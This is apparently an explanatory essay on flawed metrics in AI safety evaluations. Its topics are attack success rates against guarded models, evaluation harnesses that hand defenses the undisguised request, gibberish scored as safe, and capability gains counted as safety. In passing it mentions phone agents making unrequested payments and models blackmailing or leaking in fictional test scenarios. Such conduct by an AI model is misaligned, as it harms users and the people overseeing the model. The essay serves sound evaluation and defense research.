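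Readers often can't check either condition. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers frequently define attack success ambiguously and that the published code often omits the calculation. Researchers may not be able to correct a flawed comparison later unless they saved detailed records of each attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the existing records weren't enough.

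Their criticism doesn't apply to red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) when it aims to find problems rather than measure how common they are. A single harmful response proves that the system can produce one, and developers can investigate it without knowing the rate. Red teaming can also uncover dangers that nobody thought to include in a benchmark. But a team that finds ten problems in one system and five in another hasn't shown that the second is safer, since it may have searched the first more thoroughly.

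## Safety gains credited to the wrong cause

Even a valid comparison of attack success rates can lead readers to credit the wrong part of a system. When an operator puts a guard in front of a model, a harmful request can fail because the guard blocks it or because the model refuses it. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang and colleagues point out that published rates combine the two and that readers credit the guard with the total.

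An evaluator can separate them without running new tests. When the guard blocks a request, the system returns a fixed message and the model never receives the request, so no response can be both a block and a refusal by the model. Zhang and colleagues counted blocks by searching the saved responses for that exact message, and used a language model to judge whether each remaining response was a refusal. The guard's share is then

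guard's share of refusals = blocks / (blocks + model refusals)

### One guard with three different shares

The researchers put WildGuard, a text-only guard, in front of two small open-weight models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. Each test used the same judge and 100 harmful requests from the same collection, and the tests differed only in what the guard read.

| What WildGuard read | Blocks | Model refusals | Guard's share |
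|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | 91 (InternVL3), 36 (Pixtral) | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

A typical results table would describe all three tests in the same words. An attacker can cause either of the lower shares by choosing how to send the request, but the 99% can't occur in a running service, because the guard would have to read something the attacker has hidden. Attacks succeeded 25–48% of the time when WildGuard read the disguised requests and 1% when it read the originals. A reader who saw only the 1% would conclude that WildGuard is excellent at detecting disguised attacks.

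WildGuard and LlamaGuard read only text, so each blocked none of 300 requests sent as images, whether harmful or harmless. When the requests came as text, WildGuard blocked all 100 harmful ones and 13 of 100 ordinary harmless ones.

The total number of refusals can hide whether the guard or the underlying model produced them. With GuardReasoner-VL, a guard that can read images, the InternVL3 system refused all 100 harmful image requests. With either text-only guard, it refused 91. But GuardReasoner-VL produced 99 of the 100 refusals, while the text-only guards produced none of the 91. An operator with a text-only guard would rely entirely on InternVL3 for these requests, and replacing InternVL3 with Pixtral would cut refusals by more than half.

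A response counted as a refusal can still be harmful. In one test with disguised requests, a separate judge found harmful content in 13 of InternVL3's 34 refusals.

### What would have happened without the guard

A guard can produce most of the refusals and still prevent little harm, because the model might have refused the same requests anyway. Measuring the guard's effect requires a baseline run without it.

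| Guard and channel | Model | Guard's share of refusals | Attack success, without → with the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL, images | InternVL3 | 99% | 8% → 0% |
| GuardReasoner-VL, images | Pixtral | 100% | 60% → 2% |
| LlamaGuard, text | InternVL3 | 84% | 5% → 5% |
| LlamaGuard, text | Pixtral | 89% | 45% → 9% |

If the guard blocks a share b of harmful requests, and the model alone would have given harmful answers to a share h of those, the guard lowers the attack success rate by

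b × h

LlamaGuard blocked 81 of the 100 text requests with both models. On Pixtral, the 36-point drop implies that h was about 44%. On InternVL3 there was no drop, so the blocks made no measurable difference. LlamaGuard might still be a useful backup if someone found an attack that worked well on InternVL3, but a test can barely measure that benefit when the undefended model fails only 5% of the time.

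Comparison with a baseline can also show that a defense made things worse. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports results for 30 model-defense pairs, and in 11 of them attacks succeeded more often than on the undefended model. Some of these models had refused every attack when undefended, so even a low attack success rate was worse. The results depended mostly on the model, and the paper describes the defenses' contribution as largely noise.

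The provider's filter can be a third source of refusals. For one kind of disguised request to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's filter returned blank responses 82–93% of the time. Zhang and colleagues scored blanks as refusals, and the attack success rate was 0% with or without a defense. They excluded this case from their main comparison because no defense could have lowered the rate further.

### Information that a deployed defense would not have

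The 99% share came from a choice in the evaluation harness, the software that runs the tests. When an attack disguises a request, the benchmark usually stores both the original and the disguised version. A deployed defense receives only the disguised one. If the harness gives the defense the original, it removes the difficulty the test is supposed to measure.

Zhang and colleagues found the largest effect with ECSO, a defense for models that accept images. ECSO has the model answer a request and then judge whether its own answer is harmful. If so, the model describes the image and answers again without seeing it. ECSO does nothing when there is no image, so the researchers compared attacks sent without an image to the same attacks with an unrelated image attached. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, attack success fell from 68% to 5% when the harness gave ECSO the original requests. When ECSO got only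 what the attacker had sent, the drop was 3 points and not statistically significant. In a later run that collected both versions together, the corrected drop was 11 points, also not significant.

The size of this error depends on how the defense uses the information. The next table shows the drop in attack success, in percentage points, across two open-weight models and two kinds of disguise. The SemanticSmooth defense rewords the request several times and chooses among the responses by majority vote.

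| Defense | Drop when it reads the original request | Drop when it reads what the attacker sent |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 38 to 59 | 9 to 20 |
| ECSO | 8 to 38 | −4 to 7 |
| SemanticSmooth | 2 to 57 | 4 to 58 |

WildGuard still helps after the correction, but ECSO has no statistically significant benefit in any of the four cases. SemanticSmooth works well against one disguise and poorly against the other. The extra information barely affects its results because only the voting step uses it. SAGE, whose short refusals reduced its cost, can't receive such information separately because its input is exactly the same as the model's. In a repeat of all these tests, the three defenses came out in the same order, although one of ECSO's gaps fell from 23 points to 10.

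The researchers had predicted that the original request would help ECSO recognize harmful answers, so they tested giving the request to one step at a time. Giving it to the step that judges the answer made no significant difference. Giving it to the step that writes the final answer lowered attack success by 18 and 26 points in the two cases where the overall effect was large. There the model was answering the plain request, so the harness had in effect replaced the attack with an easier one.

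Careful evaluators could make this mistake without noticing. ECSO's reference code builds every step from a single prompt field, so it doesn't separate what the attacker sent from what the benchmark recorded. Zhang and colleagues also examined four other published codebases and a widely used benchmark, which stores the two versions side by side without labeling them. They found no other published result inflated in this way, so their own measurements are the only known case. The correction doesn't always reduce the measured benefit. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, ECSO's drop was 24 points with the original requests and 27 without them.

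### Unusable output counted as safe

A model that returned random letters would have an attack success rate of zero. It would also have no false refusals, because random letters wouldn't be counted as refusals.

*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case from tests of Circuit Breakers, a defense that alters a model's internal representations. On Llama-3-8B, none of the paper's attacks succeeded. False refusals on the hard part of OR-Bench fell by 48.6 percentage points, and accuracy on MMLU fell by only 1.6. Yet 77.1% of the responses to harmless OR-Bench prompts were gibberish, which probably explains much of the drop in false refusals. On Mistral-7B, 22.1% of these responses were gibberish.

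OR-Bench prompts resemble unsafe requests, so gibberish was probably rarer in ordinary use. The model's score on MT-Bench, which uses ordinary conversations, fell by only 0.18 out of 10. Wertheizer and colleagues were also promoting a rival defense, AnchorRep, which produced no gibberish in the same test. But anyone can confirm the problem by reading a sample of responses, which is necessary because the usual metrics would not have shown it.

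Models trained with AnchorRep often respond to harmful requests with fluent text that contains nothing usable, such as instructions involving fictional devices. The researchers manually reviewed apparently successful attacks on these models and didn't count such responses as harmful. That is reasonable for measuring harm, but the comparison with undefended models is fair only if their responses get the same review.

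Failures by AI agents can be harder to notice because they can look like safe behavior. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight agents that operate phones, using about 700 moments when the next action could cause harm. In one, a user has asked for a song and the screen shows a paid subscription. The safe action is to ask before paying. An agent that taps an irrelevant part of the screen also avoids the payment, but without showing any judgment. The table gives results for three of the agents.

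| Agent | Safe action | Unsafe action | Nothing useful | Harmless outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 89.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 92.1% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 90.5% |

Counting harmless outcomes would put AutoGLM slightly ahead of Gemini, although AutoGLM chose the safe action less than a third as often. When AutoGLM took a relevant action, it chose the unsafe one a third of the time. If it learned to operate phones as well as Gemini but made the same choices, its rate of unsafe actions would rise from 9.5% to about 24% (72.4% × 33.3%).

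*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, also counts a failed attempt as safe. Of the 18 models in the paper's main comparison, the small Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score, 0.89, compared with 0.60 for GPT-4.1. The score alone can't show how much of that lead came from refusing harmful tasks and how much from failing at them.

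Weak language skills can also make a model look safer. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) sent harmful requests to ten models that could fetch web pages, and measured how often the responses were harmful once a model had fetched a page. For four small models, the rate fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, which they handle badly. For four commercial models, it rose from 46.5% to 60.7%. In another test, the small models had to answer in Chinese or Hindi. An automated audit classified 40.0% of their non-harmful answers as genuine refusals, and 51.5% as either citing language difficulties or failing to address the task.

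*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) instructs its judge not to count garbled or irrelevant text as a refusal unless it clearly declines the request. This prevents a broken model from getting credit for refusing harmful requests. But on harmless requests, the same rule would make gibberish look like an answer, as it did with Circuit Breakers. Evaluators therefore need a separate category for unusable responses.

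### General ability counted as safety

A more capable model may also score better on a safety test without any new safety work. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, made the first systematic attempt to measure this. They converted the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks to a common scale. They used the weighted combination on which the models differed most (the first principal component) as each model's capability score. This combination captured 70.8% of the variation. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, where 100% means that both put the models in the same order and −100% means the reverse.

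| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate science | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behavior in text games | −49.9% |
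| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA tracked capability at least as closely as a typical capability test. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present a gain in capability as a gain in safety. Some of their examples are unsurprising, such as GPQA, a science test that counts as a safety benchmark only because researchers use it to study how people could supervise systems that know more than they do.

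A correlation across models doesn't show what caused a particular improvement. Ren and colleagues note that the Brier score, which measures the quality of a model's probability estimates, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models but can still show which of two methods gives a single model better-calibrated estimates. Similarly, testing the same model with and without safety training separates the effect of the training from that of a larger model. Suppose a developer's old model passes 60% of a safety test, and a larger model with new safety training passes 75%. If the larger model passes 73% without that training, the training contributed only 2 of the 15 points.

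More recent work suggests that the correlations depend heavily on the metric and the models. Wang and colleagues examined R-Judge, which asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its main metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU. The share of safe records that the models labeled correctly had a correlation of only 0.16, although both metrics came from the same answers. F1 also rewards a model that labels everything unsafe. If a share π of the records are unsafe, that strategy scores

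F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

With 52.7% unsafe records, this is 0.690, higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models.

The correlations also depend on which models are included. In the same study, the correlation between MMLU and correctly labeled safe records was 0.85 for the first nine models and 0.16 for 20. Capability was negatively correlated with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, at −0.44 for 21 models and −0.16 for 40, though that difference could be chance. The correlations that Ren and colleagues reported in 2024 may therefore not hold for current models.

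*PropensityBench* (2025) also found that general capability was largely unrelated to how readily models made unsafe choices. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet both ranked high in capability, but Gemini was among the worst models on safety, while Claude was better than most. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to individual lives, found a similar pattern among models in the same family. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

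### When capability does make a system safer

One reply is that a safety gain still counts if it comes from greater capability. If a phone agent stops making accidental payments because it reads screens better, its users are safer. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) defines AI safety as work to prevent or mitigate harm from AI systems, which would include this improvement regardless of the method.

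The phone tests partly support the reply. Across the eight agents, the correlation between general ability and how often an agent took the safe action was 0.62, calculated from the published results. General ability had a correlation of 0.91 with how often an agent did anything relevant, but only 0.24 with how often it chose safely when it did. More capable agents took more safe actions mainly because they acted more often. With only eight agents, these figures are imprecise.

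The reply doesn't justify crediting a safety intervention with the gain, or assuming that the gain extends to other kinds of harm. Ren and colleagues note that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents but could do more damage if used maliciously. Yu and colleagues make a similar point: GPT-5 is better than GPT-2 at almost everything, but it may score worse on a safety assessment because it could help with weapon design and GPT-2 can't.

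Common metrics make these causes hard to tell apart. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on a pass-or-fail rate. A pass can mean that the model recognized the danger, that a guard blocked the request, or that the model couldn't do the task. Someone choosing between two finished products for routine work may not need to know which of these happened, but an operator deciding whether to keep a guard does, because the guard may be blocking only requests that the model would have refused anyway.

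## How to check a published result for these artifacts

A reader can find many of these artifacts with only the published text and a calculator, so it is worth trying this before asking for data. Suppose a paper evaluates the guard from the 1,000-request example. The researchers sent 1,000 harmless requests, 900 of them short, with and without the guard, and concluded that the guard makes the service faster and more accurate with no loss of ability.

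| | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 88.3% |
| Mean latency | 3.80 s | 3.27 s |
| Accuracy on short questions | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Responses scored | 1,000 | 940 |

Every figure in the table is correct, but the guard delays each answered request by half a second and blocks 60 of the 100 long requests. A reader can work out much of this from the table.

### Trace the number of cases

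The first step is to compare the number of cases the researchers planned with the number they scored for each figure. Here 60 cases are missing from the second column. A case can drop out because the guard blocked it, the model refused, the request timed out, the software couldn't read the output, or the judge gave no verdict. A block leaves the user without an answer, while a judge's failure may have nothing to do with the guard, so a single count of "invalid responses" doesn't show how much the guard affected users.

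If a paper omits the number of cases scored, readers may be able to work it out from the percentages. With 50 cases, every share is a multiple of 2%, so a reported 47.9% can't cover all 50. The only total up to 50 that gives 47.9% is 48 (23 of 48), which means at least two cases are missing.

Software can also miscount. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) traced 300 reports that AI models were supposed to write about medical images. Only 297 files contained text. Two were empty and one didn't exist, but a log had marked the empty files "ok", so the count was 299. The missing reports came from different models and cases, so the models no longer had the same denominator.

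A fixed denominator avoids this, such as the 12,484 exam questions on which *JMed48k* scores every model.

### Recompute the percentages from counts

In the invented table, 88.3% of 940 requests means 830 correct answers, the only whole number that rounds to that percentage. The model gave 860 correct answers without the guard. With the guard, its accuracy on all 1,000 requests would be between 83.0% and 89.0%, depending on how many of the 60 missing ones it would have answered correctly, so the table doesn't establish that the model itself became more accurate.

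The latency figures reveal something about the missing requests. Suppose N requests took L₀ seconds on average without the guard, and the n that remained took L₁ with it. If the guard never makes a request faster, then

total time of the missing requests without the guard ≥ N × L₀ − n × L₁

Here the difference is 3,800 − 3,074 = 726 seconds, or about 12 seconds for each of the 60 missing requests. They took at least three times as long as the average request, so the fall in latency probably comes from losing them. If the paper also reports that no request took longer than 20 seconds without the guard, the reader can put an upper limit on the delay the guard adds. The missing requests then took at most 1,200 seconds in total, so the other 940 averaged at least 2.77 seconds without the guard, and the guard delayed them by at most 0.50 seconds on average.

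The row for short requests has no denominator, but the reader can narrow it down. Without the guard, the model answered 810 short requests and 50 long ones correctly. If k of the missing requests were short, then at 90.0% accuracy the remaining short requests would account for about 810 − 0.9k of the 830 correct answers, leaving 20 + 0.9k for the long ones. A guard doesn't improve answers, so the number of correct long answers can't exceed 50, and k can't exceed 33. At least 27 of the missing requests were therefore long. The guard removed at least 27% of the long requests and at most 3.7% of the short ones, and the paper reports "no loss" only for the short ones.

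Recomputing also exposes percentages with the wrong denominator. For example, AgentLeak's 41.7% is a share of all runs, not of the runs that leaked.

These calculations can undermine a published claim without establishing a new result. The radiology audit found 330 complete comparisons among the surviving files but did not rank the models on them, because nobody had planned that analysis or had clinicians check it.

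### Ask what each figure covers

Once the counts agree, the reader can compare the scope of each figure with the claim it supports.

| Reported figure | What to look for |
|---|---|
| False-refusal rate | Whether the harmless requests resemble the reader's own, and whether all the safeguards ran together |
| Attack success rate | The number of tries per goal, whether attackers could adapt to the defense, and who or what judged the responses |
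| Leak rate | Which channels could carry the data, including any that nobody measured |
| Latency | Whether blocked, abandoned and timed-out requests count, and when the clock starts |
| Capability | Whether the model writes out its answers, and how small a loss the test could detect |

For a comparison of two attack success rates to be valid, the underlying quantities also have to be comparable and each has to be measured accurately (Chouldechova et al.).

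The reader should next check that the paper measured safety and usefulness on the same system. Suppose a guard with a strict threshold lets 2% of attacks through and blocks 12% of harmless requests. With a lenient threshold, it lets 15% of attacks through and blocks 1% of harmless requests. If a paper takes its attack success rate from the strict setting and its false-refusal rate from the lenient one, it will report 2% and 1%, a combination neither setting achieves. The reader should compare the model version, guard version, threshold and system prompt in the two experiments. If any of them differ, the paper hasn't measured the trade-off.

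### Request the data that would settle it

A reader can't tell from the text of the invented paper how many long requests the guard blocked, how much it slowed the others, or whether all 60 missing cases were blocks. The easiest thing to request from the authors is a breakdown of the 940 scored responses by length. If they reply that 900 were short and 40 were long, the reader knows that all 60 missing requests were long and that 20 of the 40 scored long answers were correct.

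A log with one line per request would let a reader answer the remaining questions. Each line needs the request's group and, both with and without the guard, what happened to the request, its response time and the judge's verdict. The reader could then compare the two response times for each of the 940 requests answered both times and find the delay of 0.50 seconds. The reader could also count the blocked requests that the model had answered correctly without the guard.

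If the authors didn't keep such a log, someone has to rerun the requests, repeating each condition several times because answers can vary even when nothing has changed. Authors who can't share users' messages can usually still share the groups, outcomes and times.

### Weaken the model and see whether the benchmark notices

An unchanged benchmark score is evidence of no loss only if a loss would have changed it. Evaluators can test this by deliberately weakening the model and scoring it again. Suppose the researchers in the example alter the model so that it gets every long request wrong. Its accuracy on all 1,000 requests falls from 86% to 81%, but its score on short questions stays at 90.0%, so that row of the table can't reveal this kind of damage.

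The simplest version of the check needs no new runs. The evaluator changes a few randomly chosen correct answers to wrong ones and repeats the statistical test, changing more answers until the test detects a loss. In a paired comparison where nothing else changes, six changed answers are enough at the 5% significance level, because the probability that all six changes go the same way by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3.1%. With 200 questions, that is a loss of 3 percentage points.

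Deliberately spoiling some of a model's answers tests only whether there are enough questions to detect a drop in its score. To find out whether the questions require the ability that might be lost, the evaluator has to weaken the model itself, for example by compressing it heavily or cutting its reasoning short.

A severely damaged model can still score well on accuracy. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) studied a model compressed so that each parameter had one of three values. Its accuracy looked strong on three tests where it gave the same answer to every question. If 70% of the correct answers in a test are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" scores 70%. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on "yes" questions and on "no" questions, gives that model 50%, the same as guessing. The paper therefore counts a benchmark only if the model scores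 clearly higher than it would by guessing or by always giving the most common answer. On the ten benchmarks that qualified, the compressed model kept 77.1% of the original's performance on average.

A benchmark that is too hard can hide a loss of capability, because the score of a model that already fails almost every question can't fall much further. Chen and colleagues let their small models write out their reasoning on math problems because, when the models had to give only a final answer, accuracy was too low for the capability check to detect a real loss.

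Question format may matter too. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) compared tasks where damaged models choose an answer with tasks where they produce one. Under one correction for guessing, choosing held up better in only five of eight models, which the paper counts as a failed check of its main results. Signals that require no answer key also failed the paper's test as indicators of lost content, so they can't replace scoring the answers.

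A sensitivity check also needs unchanged cases, since a scorer that reports damage everywhere would catch every planted fault. *Agent Skills Under Change* (2026) tests updates to the written skills that AI agents use. Its scorer caught all 48 errors that the researchers planted in behavior the updates were supposed to preserve, and it passed all 48 unchanged controls. By the 3/n rule, the scorer could still miss up to about 6% of such errors, and it could miss more if real errors are subtler than planted ones.

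### An audit of an agent's own records

*When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things* (Creadore and Woakz, 2026) examines the code and records of Praxa, an AI agent system. None of its metrics concerns a safety intervention, but the errors are of the same kind. In all three cases the paper describes, the arithmetic was right but the metric's label was easy to misread.

One report on how Praxa selects tools covered 139 test cases and recorded zero "gating failures", meaning failures that would stop a new version from going ahead. That count excluded 27 failed cases because the developers had exempted known problems from the gate, which is a reasonable way to manage software. The overall pass rate was 80.6%. All 63 older cases passed, and the pass rate among the other 76 was 64.5%.

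The second case involved latency. Praxa's database had 8,843 attempted tool calls, 448 of which had no recorded duration. The 99th percentile of the rest was 2,147,483,647 milliseconds (almost 25 days), the largest number the database field can hold. All 121 calls with this value had been started by a user's device that never reported back. When the system eventually closed such a call, it recorded the time since the call began, so the field measured how long the call had been abandoned.

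Deleting the 121 extreme values would still have left the 99th percentile at more than five days, because it would not have removed other abandoned calls, whose recorded times were shorter. Among calls that Praxa's own server had observed and completed, the 99th percentile was 38 seconds. However, 437 of these 7,505 calls had no recorded duration. Of the calls that had one, 98.6% took at most 30 seconds. The share for all 7,505 could be anywhere from 92.8% to 98.7%, depending on how long the other 437 took.

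The third case was a feature that compresses a long conversation. With it, the next request used 600 input tokens, 94% less than the 10,695 used under Praxa's existing method. But the earlier request that triggered the compression used 10,790 tokens, slightly more than under the existing method. Across both requests, the reduction was 47%, and the combined response time rose by 28%. These figures come from a single conversation, so neither reduction is a reliable estimate of what users would see.

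A reader could have found the token problem in a report that gave the counts for both requests. Anyone would have suspected the latency figure, a response time of 25 days, but explaining it required the database code and the labels on each call. Creadore and Woakz didn't rerun the system, and they say their three cases don't show how often such problems occur elsewhere.

### A result that vanished after correction

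A reader should also check whether the cases are independent. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) planted a defect in each of eight code files and ran several AI review systems three times on every file, for 24 runs per system. In some versions of Kwon's own system, the AI reviewers reviewed the code twice. Two comparisons looked statistically significant, with p-values (the probability of a difference at least this large if the systems were equally good) below the usual 0.05 limit.

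| Comparison | Runs that found the defect | p, treating 24 runs as independent | p, treating 8 files as the units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two passes against one pass | 22 and 14 | 0.017 | 0.0625 |
| Another two-pass version against an outside tool | 18 and 9 | 0.019 | 0.109 |

The 24 runs weren't independent, because a system that found a defect once usually found it again. In 21 of the 32 combinations of file and system, the system found the defect in all three runs or in none. Kwon therefore repeated the analysis with an exact permutation test, which swaps the two systems' results within each file in all 256 possible ways and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one. Neither comparison remained significant.

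The first comparison could not have passed this test. The two-pass version did better on five files and tied on three, and even five differences in the same direction give a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. At least six files would have to differ to pass. Running the same eight files more often would add little, and Kwon estimates that a new study would need 12 to 25 files. The correction leaves open whether a second pass helps, since a test this small would miss most moderate improvements.

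Readers can estimate the size of this problem in other studies. If a study has n results in groups of m, and results within a group have correlation ρ, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent results. For example, 200 attack attempts at each of 40 scenarios make 8,000 results. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about 80.

Kwon's study also contains other artifacts covered earlier in this procedure. The outside tool returned nothing in 7 of its 24 runs. Kwon's main results count those empty runs as failures, giving 75% for Kwon's system and 37.5% for the outside tool. Excluding them raises the tool's figure to 53%, so the claim that Kwon's system found twice as many defects depends on counting the empty runs. In an earlier round of hand scoring, someone counted six claims in four runs that had produced no output.

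Kwon also withdrew a comparison of coverage because the two figures measured different things. The 68.5% for Kwon's system was the share of its claims that passed a verification stage, while the outside tool's 92.6% was the share that the scorer could judge. Kwon's system reached 99.4% on the second measure.

Chance variation between runs was also large. Two versions of Kwon's system used identical prompts for their first pass, yet one found the defect in 15 runs and the other in 20. Differences in the first pass accounted for six runs of the eight-run gap in the first comparison, and the second pass accounted for only two.

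The scorer was more reliable. Kwon altered 12 genuine claims about the code to make them false and mixed them with 12 unaltered ones. The scorer rejected all 12 false claims and accepted 11 of the genuine ones. It had scored perfectly on an easier test with invented claims, but Kwon points out that such a test shows only that the scorer can catch errors of that difficulty.

Logs also helped correct a mistake in a follow-up experiment. Kwon found empty result files and wrote that the system kept no record of the claims it had dropped. The log showed that the reviewing models had crashed in 22 of the runs with empty files, and it contained a warning that an empty list meant "UNREVIEWED, not clean". Kwon retracted the criticism the same day.

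### What clinical trials do about missing cases

Medical researchers have dealt with missing cases for decades. Under CONSORT, the main reporting guideline for randomized trials, a report includes a flow diagram showing how many people were assigned to each treatment, how many received it, how many dropped out and why, and how many were in the final analysis. The same accounting works for requests. In the example, it would look like this:

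| | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Blocked by the guard | 0 | 60 (all long) |
| Refused by the model | 0 | 0 |
| Timed out or unreadable | 0 | 0 |
| Scored | 1,000 | 940 |
| Correct | 860 | 830 |

Trial researchers also use intention-to-treat analysis, which counts participants in the group they were assigned to even if they stopped the treatment. Without it, a drug whose side effects drove away the sickest patients could appear to improve the health of those who remained. The equivalent for a guard is to count every request sent to the guarded system, which gives 83.0% accuracy against 86.0%.

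The intention-to-treat principle works well for outcomes that every request has, such as whether the user got a correct answer, but not for response time, which a blocked request doesn't have. Medical researchers who use it still have to follow up the patients who left the trial or make assumptions about their missing outcomes.

Counting every request, including those that got no answer, can also make two systems look more alike than they are. Suppose a fifth of the questions time out on both systems and count as wrong. If safety training lowers accuracy by 5 points on the other questions, the measured loss is 4 points. This matters most when a developer wants to show no loss. Trial researchers who test whether a new drug is no worse than an old one therefore often report a second analysis of the participants who followed the treatment plan. A report on a safety intervention can likewise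 give results for all requests and for those that both systems answered.

### What reporting standards require

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for tests of whether AI models could help with chemical or biological weapons, cites CONSORT as a precedent. Its summary checklist includes the number of test items, the exact model version, the safety mitigations active during testing, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. The item about mitigations helps a reader check whether two figures describe the same system. But the checklist has no item on excluded cases, so the invented paper could report using 1,000 test items without mentioning the 940.

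*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes a list of what a report on an AI judge should contain, including the rules for excluded cases, invalid outputs and inconclusive verdicts. For yes-or-no criteria, the list also includes the full table of agreements and disagreements between the judge and clinicians, so that readers can recompute the error rates.

Government bodies have concentrated on automated capability tests. In January 2026, the US standards institute NIST released draft voluntary guidance, which it describes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. One of the draft's three parts covers analyzing and reporting results. In July, NAAIMES, an international network that includes the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It tells evaluators to keep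 full logs of the model's and the judge's outputs, to state whether safeguards were on, and to explain how they combined the results. It also suggests searching the logs for refusals, but its guidance on running and debugging tests doesn't say how to count them. The document doesn't cover safeguard testing or how to interpret results.

*Frontier Lag* (2026) offers a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, that includes the exact model version, the date of the evaluation and the number of runs per item. The paper acknowledges that two versions of the checklist differ on which omissions should lead a journal to reject a submission without review.

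Surveys of published results suggest that readers often lack what they need for these checks. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing for 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

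Agrawal and colleagues counted faults in 12 papers on systems for running language models. Seven didn't adequately report the distribution of response times, and nine divided latency by output length in a way that could hide delays. These surveys count missing information and faults in a neighboring field, so they can't be used to estimate how many papers on safety interventions contain the artifacts described here.

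### Artifacts that leave no trace

Readers can't detect some artifacts from the paper alone. Suppose the researchers in the example had replaced the 60 blocked requests with 60 new short ones. The table would then show 1,000 responses in both columns, with an accuracy of 88.4% and a mean latency of 3.22 seconds, and readers couldn't tell from it that the guard had blocked anything.

Agrawal and colleagues found that every experiment in the paper on the serving system vLLM used one fixed batch size, with no search for the best setting for vLLM's competitors. The paper doesn't mention this, and they discovered it only by examining the published code. No results table would have revealed the curly apostrophes that hid refusals in the bias audit, or the test software that gave a defense the attacker's original request. Passing every check on the text is therefore weaker evidence when the authors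 haven't released their code and data.

Failing a check doesn't prove that a result is wrong. The drop from 1,000 to 940 is a reason to ask what happened to the other 60 requests, and the authors may have a good answer. The 88.3% is the right figure for a user who has received an answer and wants to know how far to trust it. It is misleading only as evidence that the guard made the service more accurate for everyone who sent a request.
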